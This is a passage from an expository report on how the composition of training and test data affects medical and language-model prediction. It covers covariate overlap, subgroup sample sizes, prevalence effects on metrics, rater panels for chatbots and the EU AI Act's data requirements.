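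Some participants in the debate say that prediction needs representative data. In *Is representativeness the right question?*, Schooling and Jones (2014) call representative studies immensely valuable for building models that sort people by risk. They add that representativeness is specific to a time and place, so these models need regular updates. Rothman and colleagues' argument is therefore weak support for ignoring the make-up of the data for a medical prediction model.

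The weighted-average identity applies to measuring a model's performance. Training is different because a flexible model can learn the right prediction for each combination of covariates separately. If it has enough records of every combination, it needs no weights, and the mix in the training data hardly matters. A simpler model has to compromise between combinations, so the mix affects which people it serves best.

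A trained model also makes predictions for combinations of characteristics that are absent from its training data. Suppose the data contain younger women with a 5% risk of a disease, younger men with a 10% risk and older men with a 20% risk, but no older women. A model in which being female subtracts 5 percentage points from the risk predicts 15% for older women. A model in which being female halves the risk predicts 10%. Both models fit the data perfectly, so the data cannot show which is right. Degtiar and Rose note that such assumptions can replace overlap, but the accuracy of the result then depends on the assumption.

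### A missing group in a Ugandan experiment

Huang applies the formula for missing people to an experiment with cash grants in northern Uganda. In 2008 the government invited young adults to propose a business or a course of vocational training, screened the applications, and gave money to a random selection of those who remained. Among the 2,005 participants analysed, the grants increased training by an average of 337 hours over the following two years.

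Huang then weighted the participants to resemble 18,041 people in a household survey of the region on characteristics such as age, gender, education and possessions. The estimated effect fell to 207 hours, and its standard error rose from 16 to 68. Discarding 94% of an unweighted sample would reduce precision by about the same amount.

The weights could not correct for the application process. Everyone in the experiment had enough initiative to apply and had passed the screening, whereas many people in the region would neither have applied nor passed. Measuring initiative wouldn't help, because the experiment included nobody who lacked the initiative to apply.

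Huang proposes a summary number for how serious such a gap would have to be. For training it is 0.37, meaning the average effect would fall to zero if 37% of the population had no counterpart in the experiment and belonging to that group explained 37% of the variation in the effect. For earnings it is 0.18, which suggests a more fragile result. The weighted estimate for earnings was already uncertain, at 7,220 Ugandan shillings with a standard error of 7,140.

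These summary numbers are hard to interpret without converting them back into effects. For the average effect to be zero, a grant would have to reduce training by about 350 hours for each person in the missing 37%. But participants without a grant averaged only about 45 hours of training, so a reduction that large is impossible if the missing people would have trained about as much without one. If grants had no effect on the missing 37%, the average effect for the region would still be about 130 hours. The conclusion that grants increased training is therefore stronger than one might infer from 0.37, although the size of the increase remains uncertain.

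### How to check for overlap

Comparing averages and ranges is a common first check, but it can completely miss poor overlap. Dataset A matches the target population in its share of women, share of older people and range of ages, but those figures don't show whether it includes any older women. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2020) object in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* that such comparisons can't show where in the data two groups overlap.

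A participation score is the probability, given all of a person's covariates, that their record came from the dataset rather than from a sample of the target population. An analyst estimates it by training a model on the two sources combined. If the sources are equally large, older women in dataset B have a score of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or 17%. The importance weight is the odds that a record came from the target sample, here 83/17, or 5. In dataset A, older women have a score of zero and no usable weight.

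Degtiar and Rose describe an index by Elizabeth Tipton that summarises these scores. The analyst sorts the scores into bins and, for each bin, multiplies the proportion of the dataset that falls in it by the proportion of the target sample that does. The index is the sum of the square roots of these products, and it runs from 0 to 1. Results should generalise well if the index is above 0.9, and generalising would be very difficult if it is below 0.5.

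Dataset B scores 0.93 and dataset A scores 0.71, so the index ranks them correctly. But a dataset can score high even if it leaves out a minority group. If the missing group makes up 10% of the population and the dataset matches the population in every other way, the index is √0.9, or about 0.95.

The same model can serve as a direct test of whether two datasets differ. If a classifier can't tell the data from the target sample, its AUC will be close to 0.5. The test has several weaknesses:

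- A simple classifier can miss a gap. One that considers sex and age separately, without their combination, has an AUC of 0.5 on dataset A, although half of the population is absent.
- A high AUC doesn't show whether weights can solve the problem. The best possible classifier has an AUC of 0.75 on dataset A and 0.69 on dataset B, which are similar values for a dataset beyond repair and one that weights can correct.
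- The classifier looks for any difference, including differences that don't matter. Degtiar and Rose make the same criticism of participation scores, which give most weight to whatever predicts participation, not to whatever changes the result.

An analyst can divide the target population by how well the data cover it, instead of reducing the comparison to one number. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (Lu and Basu, 2024) uses three groups. People are unrepresented if nobody like them could be in the study, for instance because of its entry rules. They are under-represented if their participation score is very low, and otherwise well represented. The population average is the average of the three groups' results, weighted by each group's share of the population.

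Lu and Basu use weighting to estimate the result for the well-represented group. For the other two groups, they calculate how the overall conclusion would change under different assumptions. They separate under-represented people because these people's records need huge weights, and the variance of the estimate grows without limit as scores approach zero. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, and they suggest setting it by deciding what proportion of the population to keep in the well-represented group.

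None of these scores tells a doctor which patients the data cover. Oberst and colleagues developed a program, OverRule, that describes the area of overlap in short logical rules, much like the entry criteria of a clinical trial. It works in three steps:

1. It looks for the smallest region that contains nearly all the records and that simple rules can describe. To do so, it learns to distinguish real records from artificial ones scattered evenly over all possible values.
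2. Within that region, it estimates how likely a person with given covariates is to belong to each of the groups under comparison.
3. It finds further rules that describe where every group has a sufficient probability.

The program is meant mainly for comparing patients who received different treatments, but the groups could also be a dataset and a target population. For dataset A, a correct description would be "younger women or older men". A reader would see the gap from that description but not from the PPRs. In tests on real data, short rules often identified the overlap about as accurately as methods that produce no readable description.

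A developer who finds a gap can collect the missing kinds of records or narrow the target population. Huang warns that narrowing the population changes the question. A model that works for everyone the data cover may still be useful, but its developer can no longer claim to know how it performs for people the data don't cover.

### Many covariates

Overlap becomes harder to achieve with every added covariate. LifeLines, a Dutch health study, recruited more than 150,000 adults in a region with 1.2 million. In *Representativeness of the LifeLines Cohort Study*, Klijs, Scholtens and colleagues (2015) weighted the participants to match the region on 56 combinations of age band, sex, marital status and type of area. They wanted to include migrant status but could not, because some combinations involving older migrants were empty.

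The gaps arise partly because few participants belong to two small groups at once. Non-Western migrants made up 1.5% of the participants, and people aged 75 and over made up 1.4%. If age and migrant status were unrelated, about 32 of the 151,481 participants would belong to both groups, spread across eight combinations of sex, marital status and type of area. In fact, migrants were especially scarce in the oldest age bands. The study design also caused some gaps, because general practitioners did not invite patients who couldn't read Dutch.

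Weighting on few covariates avoids empty combinations but leaves other differences in place. After weighting, 4.8% of LifeLines participants had only an elementary education, compared with 13.8% in a survey of the same region. The share who had ever smoked was 54%, compared with 66%. If education or smoking affects the outcome, estimates weighted on the four original characteristics will still be wrong.

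Small differences also add up. Suppose several unrelated characteristics each occur in 50% of the target population but 40% of the dataset. The PPR is 0.8 for people with a characteristic and 1.2 for those without it, so the dataset just passes the usual audit for every characteristic. The table shows the effect of weighting the dataset on all of these characteristics together.

| Number of characteristics | Effective size of 10,000 records | AUC for telling data from target |
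|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,600 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 6,650 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 1,300 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 170 | 0.92 |

Real characteristics are often related, so the loss would usually be smaller than this. Analysts can also reduce it by leaving out characteristics that don't matter. But that requires knowing which ones matter, and Degtiar and Rose consider omitting a relevant covariate a worse mistake than including an unnecessary one.

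Another option is to use data from similar combinations. For example, a statistical model might estimate the result for older migrants partly from older people and partly from younger migrants. Degtiar and Rose describe a version of this method that estimates a result for every combination, then weights each estimate by that combination's share of the population. The method works with sparse data, but it again replaces missing evidence with an assumption that the combinations resemble each other.

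Overlap on raw image data is impossible because no two X-rays have identical pixels, so a new patient's X-ray never matches one in the training data. Overlap can only be meaningful for a short list of features, such as the angle of view and the stage of the disease, or for the numbers that a trained network extracts from each image, which the latent separation test uses. A developer then has to assume that those features or numbers capture everything relevant.

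### Unmeasured causes

When nobody knows which characteristics are relevant, random sampling helps because it brings all of them into the data in roughly their true proportions, whether or not anyone has measured them. Degtiar and Rose note that a random sample of the target population satisfies the stability condition automatically, while any other sample satisfies it only if researchers have measured every characteristic that matters. *The ECOUTER methodology for stakeholder engagement in translational research* (2017) makes a similar point about estimating how common diabetes is. Researchers could weight each subgroup correctly if they could observe it, but the relevant subgroups are often unobserved, and the estimate then depends on unknown weights.

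Suppose that half of older women in the target population are frail, and that the model is right for 50% of frail older women and 90% of the others, which gives the 70% average in the table. If only a tenth of the older women in Dataset B are frail, and nobody has recorded frailty, the model's measured accuracy for older women will be 86%. The weighted figure for the whole population becomes 89% instead of 85%, even though Dataset B contains every combination of sex, age and frailty.

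Matching group shares exactly would not prevent this error. Unmeasured causes are therefore a reason to select randomly within groups, rather than to match the groups' shares by any convenient means.

Subgroups can still be useful as a substitute for an unmeasured cause. Sikorski and colleagues describe efavirenz, an HIV drug tested in the United States. A mutation that slows the body's processing of the drug is much more common in Zimbabwe, so the American results on side effects did not represent Zimbabweans. If researchers record the mutation, they need enough carriers, who can come from any country. If they don't record it, they need data from Zimbabwe, because nationality or ancestry then provides information that their other covariates lack.

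Messinger and colleagues give the comparable example of people deficient in the enzyme G6PD, who can develop a dangerous form of anaemia after taking some malaria drugs and antibiotics. The deficiency is more common among people with African, Mediterranean, Middle Eastern or South-East Asian ancestry. Ancestry is a crude substitute for an enzyme test because it can't show which individuals are deficient. But a dataset with neither the test results nor these groups may contain too few deficient people to reveal the danger.

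### Different outcomes for the same covariates

Stability can fail even when researchers have measured all the known risk factors. SCORE, a European system for predicting deaths from cardiovascular disease, uses the same risk factors everywhere but has separate models for high-risk and low-risk countries, so a person with a given age, blood pressure and cholesterol level has a different predicted risk depending on the country. Schooling and Jones note that a country can also move from high risk to low risk. A model trained on data from a high-risk country may therefore give wrong predictions in a low-risk one, even if the data include every combination of risk factors found there.

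The same problem arises when an instrument measures one group less accurately. For example, overlap in pulse oximeter readings doesn't show that patients are comparable, because the same reading can correspond to a lower blood oxygen level in people with darker skin.

Researchers can restore stability by adding country or skin colour as a covariate, but overlap must then hold for the longer list. The data must include records from low-risk countries, or from darker-skinned patients with each reading, and other people's records can no longer substitute for them. Subgroup membership is then one of the relevant characteristics, which brings back part of the case for counting subgroups.

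Some covariates can't be added in this way. Degtiar and Rose give the example of applying results from teaching hospitals to community clinics. If the type of facility changes the outcome, the teaching-hospital data contain no record with the right value, and only data from community clinics can supply one.

### When overlap sets the limit and when numbers do

Overlap guarantees only that a combination can occur in the data, and there may be only one record of it. The table compares the typical error (the root mean square) when an analyst estimates the model's overall accuracy from each of the two earlier datasets. Dataset B has the correct weights.

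| Total records | Older women in B | Error with dataset A | Error with dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 6.3 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 5 | 5.8 points | 5.7 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.0 points | 0.6 points |

With 60 records, dataset A, which lacks overlap, gives a slightly better estimate than dataset B, because three older women determine a quarter of B's result. As the datasets grow, B's error keeps falling, while A's never falls below 5 points. The main limit therefore shifts from the number of records to missing combinations as a dataset grows. The size at which B becomes more accurate depends on how differently the model works for the people missing from A. If the model worked equally well for everyone, A would give the right answer despite its gaps.

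Estimating performance for one subgroup takes many more records than this. With 50 older women, the margin of error for their accuracy is about 13 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 323 older women. A developer would need about 6,500 records in total if they kept dataset B's proportions, or about 1,300 if they used proportional balance. Recruiting another 273 older women would achieve the same precision with far fewer new records. The PPR isn't useful for this decision because it doesn't depend on dataset size.

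Covariate overlap and subgroup counts both limit what a model can learn when subgroup membership changes the outcome for people who are otherwise alike. To correct for the oximeter error, a model needs data on darker-skinned patients at every relevant oxygen reading, including their true oxygen levels, with enough patients at each reading to estimate the difference. A dataset could include darker-skinned patients in proportion to their share of the population and still have almost none near the readings at which doctors decide on treatment.

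## How should a benchmark be composed to test a model on different groups?

Training on one group's records can improve or worsen a model's predictions for another group, whereas test records only provide evidence about its performance, mostly on people like those in the records. The best mix for a benchmark therefore depends on what the developer wants to measure. A random sample of the target population, with each group in its true proportion, estimates how often the model will be right in use. Disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each subgroup, needs enough cases from every subgroup, however small its share of the population.

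### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a model is right for 90% of one group and 85% of another. A benchmark can miss this gap by chance, and its power is the probability of detecting it. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap where there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, this requires:

records per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

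The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. In this example, each group needs about 680 records, or 1,360 in total. If the weaker group makes up 2% of a proportional test set, the same power requires about 20,300 records, of which about 400 come from that group. Adding more records from the larger group would hardly help, because the comparison needs about 400 from the weaker group no matter how many come from the larger one.

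| Accuracy in larger / smaller group | Records per group, equal balance | Total, equal balance | Total, proportional balance with a 2% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 80% | 200 | 390 | 6,300 |
| 90% / 85% | 680 | 1,360 | 20,300 |
| 90% / 88% | 3,800 | 7,700 | 105,000 |

Estimating the population average from an equally balanced test set requires weighting each group's result by its population share. This gives 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 85% = 89.9%, whereas the unweighted average is 87.5%. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a proportional test set of the same size.

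A mixed design avoids this loss. The developer draws a random sample of 1,360 people, about 27 of whom belong to the small group, and then adds about 480 more from that group. The resulting 1,840 records give 80% power to detect the gap, and weighting them gives an estimate of the population average as precise as the one from the random sample alone.

### Why a large benchmark can hold few usable cases

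A comparison of true positive rates uses only people who have the disease. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that the number of sick people in the smaller group limits the comparison's precision. If 10% of each group are sick, finding 680 sick people in each group takes a random sample of 6,800 from each.

Developers can reduce that number by adding sick people. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) did this in *meval* for five racial groups in MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays. They sought 35 X-rays per group for each of 11 labels (ten diseases and "no finding") and got 1,757 test images. The share of diseased X-rays that their model wrongly labelled "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, but the AUC for that label did not.

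The number of cases may explain part of that contrast. The comparison of error rates used roughly 300 X-rays per group. The AUC also depends on the 35 or so X-rays without a finding, so an AUC of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about 0.09. The test could easily have missed a real difference. Lotfinia and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they found the same pattern with about 10,000 test patients at each of two hospitals.

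A test set can also contain more images than patients. One that Lotfinia and colleagues used has 25,596 images from 2,797 patients. Images of the same patient tend to resemble each other, so the researchers calculated uncertainty by resampling whole patients.

Comparing many groups makes chance findings more likely. If a model is right for 85% of people in each of five groups, and the benchmark has 200 records per group, the best and worst results will differ by about 6 points on average. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Sutariya and Petersen correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With the simplest such correction, the first example would need about 1,300 records per group for 20 comparisons, up from 680.

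Published evaluations often fall short of such numbers:

- According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, many studies that test a clinical model on new patients are too small.
- *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) examined whether clinical subgroups were large enough to reveal a difference in performance between two types of model. Only 57 of 156 were.
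- In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), a study of heart ultrasound, the confidence interval for a model's balanced accuracy was 21 percentage points wide for white patients and at least 67 points wide for every other racial or ethnic group.
- *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) simulated a test that compares two groups' ROC curves. With 500 records per group, it had 80% power only if the AUCs differed by at least 0.1. When groups or outcomes were unbalanced, power remained low even with 2,000 records in total.

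When no more records are available, analysts can borrow information from other groups. *SureMap* (2024) contrasts a group's own average, which is right in the long run but noisy when the group is small, with the overall average, which is stable but the same for every group. A weighted average of the two is a compromise between these extremes. For example, suppose a model is right for 90% of all people but for only 18 of 25 people (72%) in one group. If groups' true accuracies typically differ from the overall figure by about 3 points, the best compromise is about 86%.

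*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses a related method that estimates results for combinations of attributes from the pattern across all groups. This was considerably more accurate than averaging each group separately, including for groups with fewer than 25 records. But these methods pull unusual results towards the average or the general pattern. If the model is right for only 72% of the small group, an estimate of 86% hides most of the problem.

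### How prevalence changes a group's score

Even with ample data, some measures are not comparable between groups. As the skin cancer case showed, one of these is precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Suppose a model is equally good at recognising the disease in two groups of 1,000 people, flagging 90% of sick people and clearing 90% of healthy ones (its specificity) in each. In a group with a prevalence of 20%, it flags 180 sick people and 80 healthy ones, so the PPV is 69%. In a group with a prevalence of 5%, it flags 45 sick people and 95 healthy ones, so the PPV is 32%.

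Accuracy also depends on prevalence, unless the true positive rate and specificity are equal. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the model for detecting an enlarged heart had a true positive rate of 47% and a specificity of 94%. Even if those rates applied to every subgroup, accuracy would be 90% in a subgroup where 8% of images show the condition and 65% in one where 61% do. The true positive rate also ranged from 10% to 98% across the subgroups that the automated search found, so prevalence alone did not explain the differences in accuracy.

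The same study shows how comparing accuracy alone can hide differences in the kinds of errors a model makes. The model was right for 83% of Black patients' images, compared with 87% overall, but it found 60% of the enlarged hearts among Black patients, compared with 47% overall. Its specificity was lower for Black patients (89% against 94%), and the AUC was 0.86 in both cases. The model therefore missed a smaller share of enlarged hearts among Black patients but raised false alarms more often.

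Adding sick people to a benchmark to increase its power creates a similar distortion. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) used equal numbers of people with and without type 2 diabetes and warns that its precision (PPV) figures may be optimistic. About 11.6% of people in the United States have diabetes. A model with a true positive rate and specificity of 90% would have a PPV of 90% on such a benchmark but 54% at the real prevalence. Developers can correct the PPV by weighting sick and healthy people to match their shares of the target population.

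Groups with different prevalence also can't have equal results on every measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains this with a relationship that Alexandra Chouldechova used in 2017. If p is the prevalence:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

If two groups have the same PPV but different prevalence, their true and false positive rates can't both be equal unless the model is perfect. In one example, the outcome occurs in 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and the predicted probabilities are accurate in both. With a threshold of 0.5, the PPVs are similar, at 73% and 69%. But the false positive rate is 27% in group A and 9% in group B, and the model misses 28% of cases in A and 53% in B. An auditor would therefore find a much larger disparity by comparing error rates than by comparing PPV.

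### What a gap between groups can mean

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined what performance gaps between groups to expect from the best possible model in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They assumed that the data are accurate and representative, and considered several ways groups can differ. In each case, the best possible model may perform better for some groups than for others. The table gives the four basic cases, using disease as the outcome.

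| Case | How the groups differ | Reading a gap | Reading the absence of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | They have different characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk | Expected if one group has more borderline cases | The model may be making avoidable errors in the group with easier cases |
| Outcome shift | People with the same characteristics have different risks | Expected, and a model that ignores group membership will misjudge some groups' risk | The model may overestimate risk in one group and underestimate it in the other |
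| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Expected in accuracy and PPV, but not in true positive rates if the model ignores group membership | Any model that ignores group membership has equal true positive rates, even a poor one |
| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common but looks different | Expected if the signs are clearer in one group | The model may be failing to use the clearer signs |

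When prevalence differs between groups (label shift), giving the model each patient's group improves its predictions, because it can adjust for prevalence. But this also makes the groups' error rates diverge, so a developer who insisted on equal error rates would have to reject the more accurate model.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to test whether a known difference between groups explains a gap in performance. They weight the whole population to match a group's mix of some characteristic, then subtract the population's weighted result from the group's result. For example, a model might be right for 95% of clear cases and 75% of borderline ones in both group A and group B. If clear cases make up 80% of A and 40% of B, its accuracy is 91% for A and 83% for B. When the whole population is weighted to contain 40% clear cases, the model's accuracy on it is also 83%. The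 controlled difference for B is therefore zero, so the mix of cases explains the gap.

What to control for depends on the case. Under covariate shift, the analyst should control for the characteristics that the model uses. Under label shift, the analyst should control for the outcome, provided the model ignores group membership. In the other two cases, neither control is enough, and the analyst has to compare people with the same predicted risk, where the prediction comes from the best model that takes group membership into account. If the gap disappears, a given predicted risk means the same thing in every group.

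Pfohl and colleagues tried this on census data from California. Differences in the input characteristics explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups in predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, but generally did not explain the gaps in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs also improved the insurance predictions for nearly all groups, which suggests that people with the same characteristics had different chances of enrolment depending on their group.

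A controlled difference of zero doesn't prove that the model is good. In the example with clear and borderline cases, the model may get only 75% of the borderline cases right because the training data contained too few of them. Better data might raise that to 90% and help group B most, yet in the controlled comparison the whole gap would appear to come from the mix of cases. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate poor fit from unavoidable difficulty.

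The method also fails when the characteristics reveal the group. X-rays identify a patient's sex almost perfectly, so if an analyst weights all patients so that their X-rays resemble women's, nearly all of the weight goes to women. The analyst is then comparing women with themselves, and the difference is close to zero regardless of how the model performs.

Selection into the data is even harder to detect. If sick members of one group are more likely than everyone else to enter the dataset, a model will overestimate that group's risk, and a benchmark drawn from the same records will make the overestimates look accurate. The best model's predictions still hold in the target population if selection depends only on the characteristics the model uses, but not if it depends on both the group and the outcome, and the data alone can't show that it does.

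Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting controlled comparisons alongside ordinary results for each group. They advise choosing control variables based on how the data arose and stating any assumptions about selection. When the causes are unknown, the same comparisons can test an assumption such as covariate shift. This is sensible advice for a large benchmark, but controlling for several characteristics divides small groups further, leaving even fewer cases to compare.

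### Matching groups on disease prevalence

In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) resampled MIMIC-CXR test images so that demographic groups were equally represented while disease prevalence stayed the same. They then compared three ways of adapting Rad-DINO, a model that converts X-rays into numerical features, to recognise eight labels. The most complex method had the highest AUC for every label, but it widened the gaps between subgroups for some labels and narrowed them for others.

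The resampling method comes from *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), which argued that a random split gives the test set the same imbalances as the training set and so makes disparities hard to interpret. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of White patients' X-rays but only 16% of Black patients' showed fluid around the lungs, and Black patients were also a few years younger on average. Some of the gaps in error rates shrank after resampling, so an unadjusted comparison would probably have overstated the model's contribution to them.

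But a matched test set removes real differences in prevalence between groups, and these affect how often a positive prediction is correct. If a model had a true positive rate and specificity of 90% for everyone, its positive predictive value (PPV) for fluid around the lungs would be 77% for White patients and 63% for Black patients at the prevalences in MIMIC-CXR. A larger share of the Black patients it flagged therefore wouldn't have the condition. On a test set with the same prevalence in both groups, the two PPVs would be equal.

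Gupta and colleagues also report only the AUC, a limitation they acknowledge, and the AUC can't reveal the unequal false positive rates that a shared threshold often produces. Resampling also adds no new evidence. MIMIC-CXR has few Asian patients, and repeating their images makes the groups equal in size but leaves the results for Asian patients as uncertain as before. Developers therefore need the original test set to see how the model will perform in use, as well as the matched set to help explain that performance.

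### What should a language model's benchmark represent?

Nobody has a complete list of the questions people will ask a chatbot, whereas a hospital can list its patients. It is also less obvious what the records in a chatbot benchmark should represent. In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) recommend that developers decide what and whom a benchmark should represent. Of the 32 papers they examined from the 2022 NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, about a third built on existing datasets, about a third collected data from the web, and only three explicitly considered groups when constructing the dataset.

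Bergman and colleagues give the example of a program that detects hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of posts would come mostly from Brazil, with few from Angola or Mozambique. Equal numbers from each country would help, but the Mozambican posts might still cover only a few kinds of hate speech. They therefore propose "subject-domain" representation, in which the benchmark covers the variety of relevant cases within each group. If Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful expressions as Brazil, the benchmark might need ten times as many examples from Portugal, despite its smaller population. Giving more weight to a few examples from Portugal would not be enough, because it would add no new expressions.

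A benchmark should represent the groups whose words or images the system processes, and these people are often not the system's users. For example, a benchmark for a program that reads X-rays should represent patients rather than the doctors who use the program.

This proposal applies the idea of coverage within each group. It works well for finding failures but less well for estimating performance in use. If one expression accounts for half of all hate speech and a hundred others share the rest, a benchmark with one example of each is a poor guide to how many hateful posts the program will catch, unless the developer also knows how common each expression is. Bergman and colleagues leave the choice of groups and cases to research and consultation with experts and affected communities, so two careful developers could build different benchmarks.

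Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, classified the 18,707 consumer questions in six public health benchmarks, most with a language model and the rest with simple rules. Only 4.6% of the questions concerned adults aged 65 and over, and 6.4% concerned children. In 5.5%, the purpose was to manage a chronic disease, although chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. Rajkomar and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks mostly test models on a "standard adult".

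The low figure for older adults is partly a result of the counting method, which relied on clues in the question. A 70-year-old who asked about back pain without mentioning age would probably count as a standard adult. Some questions are also closely related. The benchmarks include 3,271 prompts about data from wearable devices, which their developers generated from only 857 invented cases.

The choice of reference population is just as important. Rajkomar and colleagues compare the benchmarks with visits to doctors' offices, which number 550 a year per 100 people aged 65 and over, and 173 per 100 people aged 18 to 44. But people may ask a chatbot different questions from those they take to a doctor. A poll the paper cites found that younger and uninsured adults were especially likely to use AI for health information. For estimating average performance in use, the right reference population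 is the questions people ask the system. Companies that run chatbots could sample these from their logs, but outside researchers usually can't. The logs would also omit people who don't yet use the system, which matters if the developer hopes to reach them.

For safety, the number of test cases is more informative than their share. The six benchmarks together contain 861 questions about older adults, which by the earlier calculation is enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85%, if all the questions could be scored the same way. Rajkomar and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that benchmarks provide no evidence for the categories they identify, although a single benchmark may well have too few questions.

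The shortage is much clearer for suicidal thoughts, which appear in 73 questions. Only nine are in the newer benchmarks, which include simulated conversations. A chatbot that handled all nine well could still fail in more than a quarter of such cases. If suicidal thoughts are equally rare in real use, a proportional benchmark would also contain too few cases, so developers need to add more deliberately.

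### Whose judgements define a good answer?

A medical benchmark usually has a correct diagnosis for each case. Many questions put to a chatbot, such as whether abortion is wrong, have no agreed answer, so developers rely on people's ratings. The choice of raters then partly determines which model scores best.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the replies. They sought samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to census figures on age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they aimed for similar numbers from each world region, because a sample in proportion to the available online workers would have been mostly European and North American. The participants held 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversial topics.

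The groups differed in what they asked as well as what they liked. Kirk and colleagues measured this by dividing a group's share of the conversations on a topic by its expected share, a ratio that works like the PPR. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. A different set of raters would therefore have produced different test questions.

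The ranking of the models also depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced very different rankings. The models are now old, but the effect of small samples doesn't depend on which models people rate.

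Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each chose one model for everyone, the one the panel rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited the wider population. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. In the US data, panels of 100 men tended to make worse choices for the population than census-matched panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people made slightly better choices than the census-matched panels for the population as a whole but worse choices for people who were not white, a difference that a population average would hide.

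These results come from English-speaking online workers, and a census-matched sample of 300 includes only about six people from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Recruiting more people from small groups would measure their preferences more precisely, as it does for accuracy. With population weights, a medical benchmark measures a fact, the share of patients for whom the model is right. But when people disagree about what a good answer is, the weights determine whose preferences count most in the score. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among four, so a single average score would hide a lot of disagreement however developers chose the panel.

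## What do laws, regulators and standards require of a dataset's composition?

The European Union's AI Act, draft guidance from the FDA and the STANDING Together recommendations on health data all call on developers to justify the make-up of their data. None sets a minimum PPR or any other fixed share for each group.

A hypothetical example helps show what they require instead. A company has trained a program to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. One ethnic group makes up 20% of the people with diabetes whom the program will serve but only 14% of the 10,000 training records, so its PPR is 0.7, which most auditors would call under-representation. The test set has 2,000 patients in the same proportions as the training data, including 280 from the group. Of these, 40 have the disease, and the program detects it in 34 (85%).

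### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's data rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include programs for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. If a system involves no training, for example because experts wrote its rules by hand, only the testing data must meet these conditions.

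The data must have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people "in relation to whom" the company intends the system to be used. For the eye program, these people are the patients, not the doctors who operate it.

Companies must also consider the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes an eye-screening algorithm that detected 87% of cases in validation but only 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India, where its specificity fell as low as 14%. This was partly because the clinics' routine cameras took poorer pictures than those in the validation data. Counting patients by ethnic group would not have revealed that problem.

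Article 10 doesn't define "sufficiently" or "appropriate", and it contains no numbers. On a plain reading, a proportional dataset could fail because it held too few people from a small group, and adding enough of them could make it pass even if it were no longer proportional. Several datasets can also meet the conditions together, so the company could fill its shortfall with records from another hospital. But Tan and colleagues found that such additions sometimes make a model worse for the group they are meant to help.

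The article also requires companies to state what they assume the data measure and represent, and to assess whether they have enough suitable data. They must look for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. They must also identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

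The article emphasizes systems whose outputs influence later inputs. If the eye program missed more cases in one group, for example, fewer of that group's cases might reach a specialist, and future training data would understate how common the disease is in that group.

The requirement also covers labels. A recital (an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law) in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* applies the phrase "sufficiently representative" to datasets "including the labels". This addition is useful because Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels can do more damage than missing records.

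### Using data on ethnicity to look for bias

The company can't calculate a PPR for an ethnic group without knowing patients' ethnicity, which EU law treats as a special category of personal data. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* allows a company to use such data to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The company must also restrict access to the data, record why it needed them, and not share them with other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

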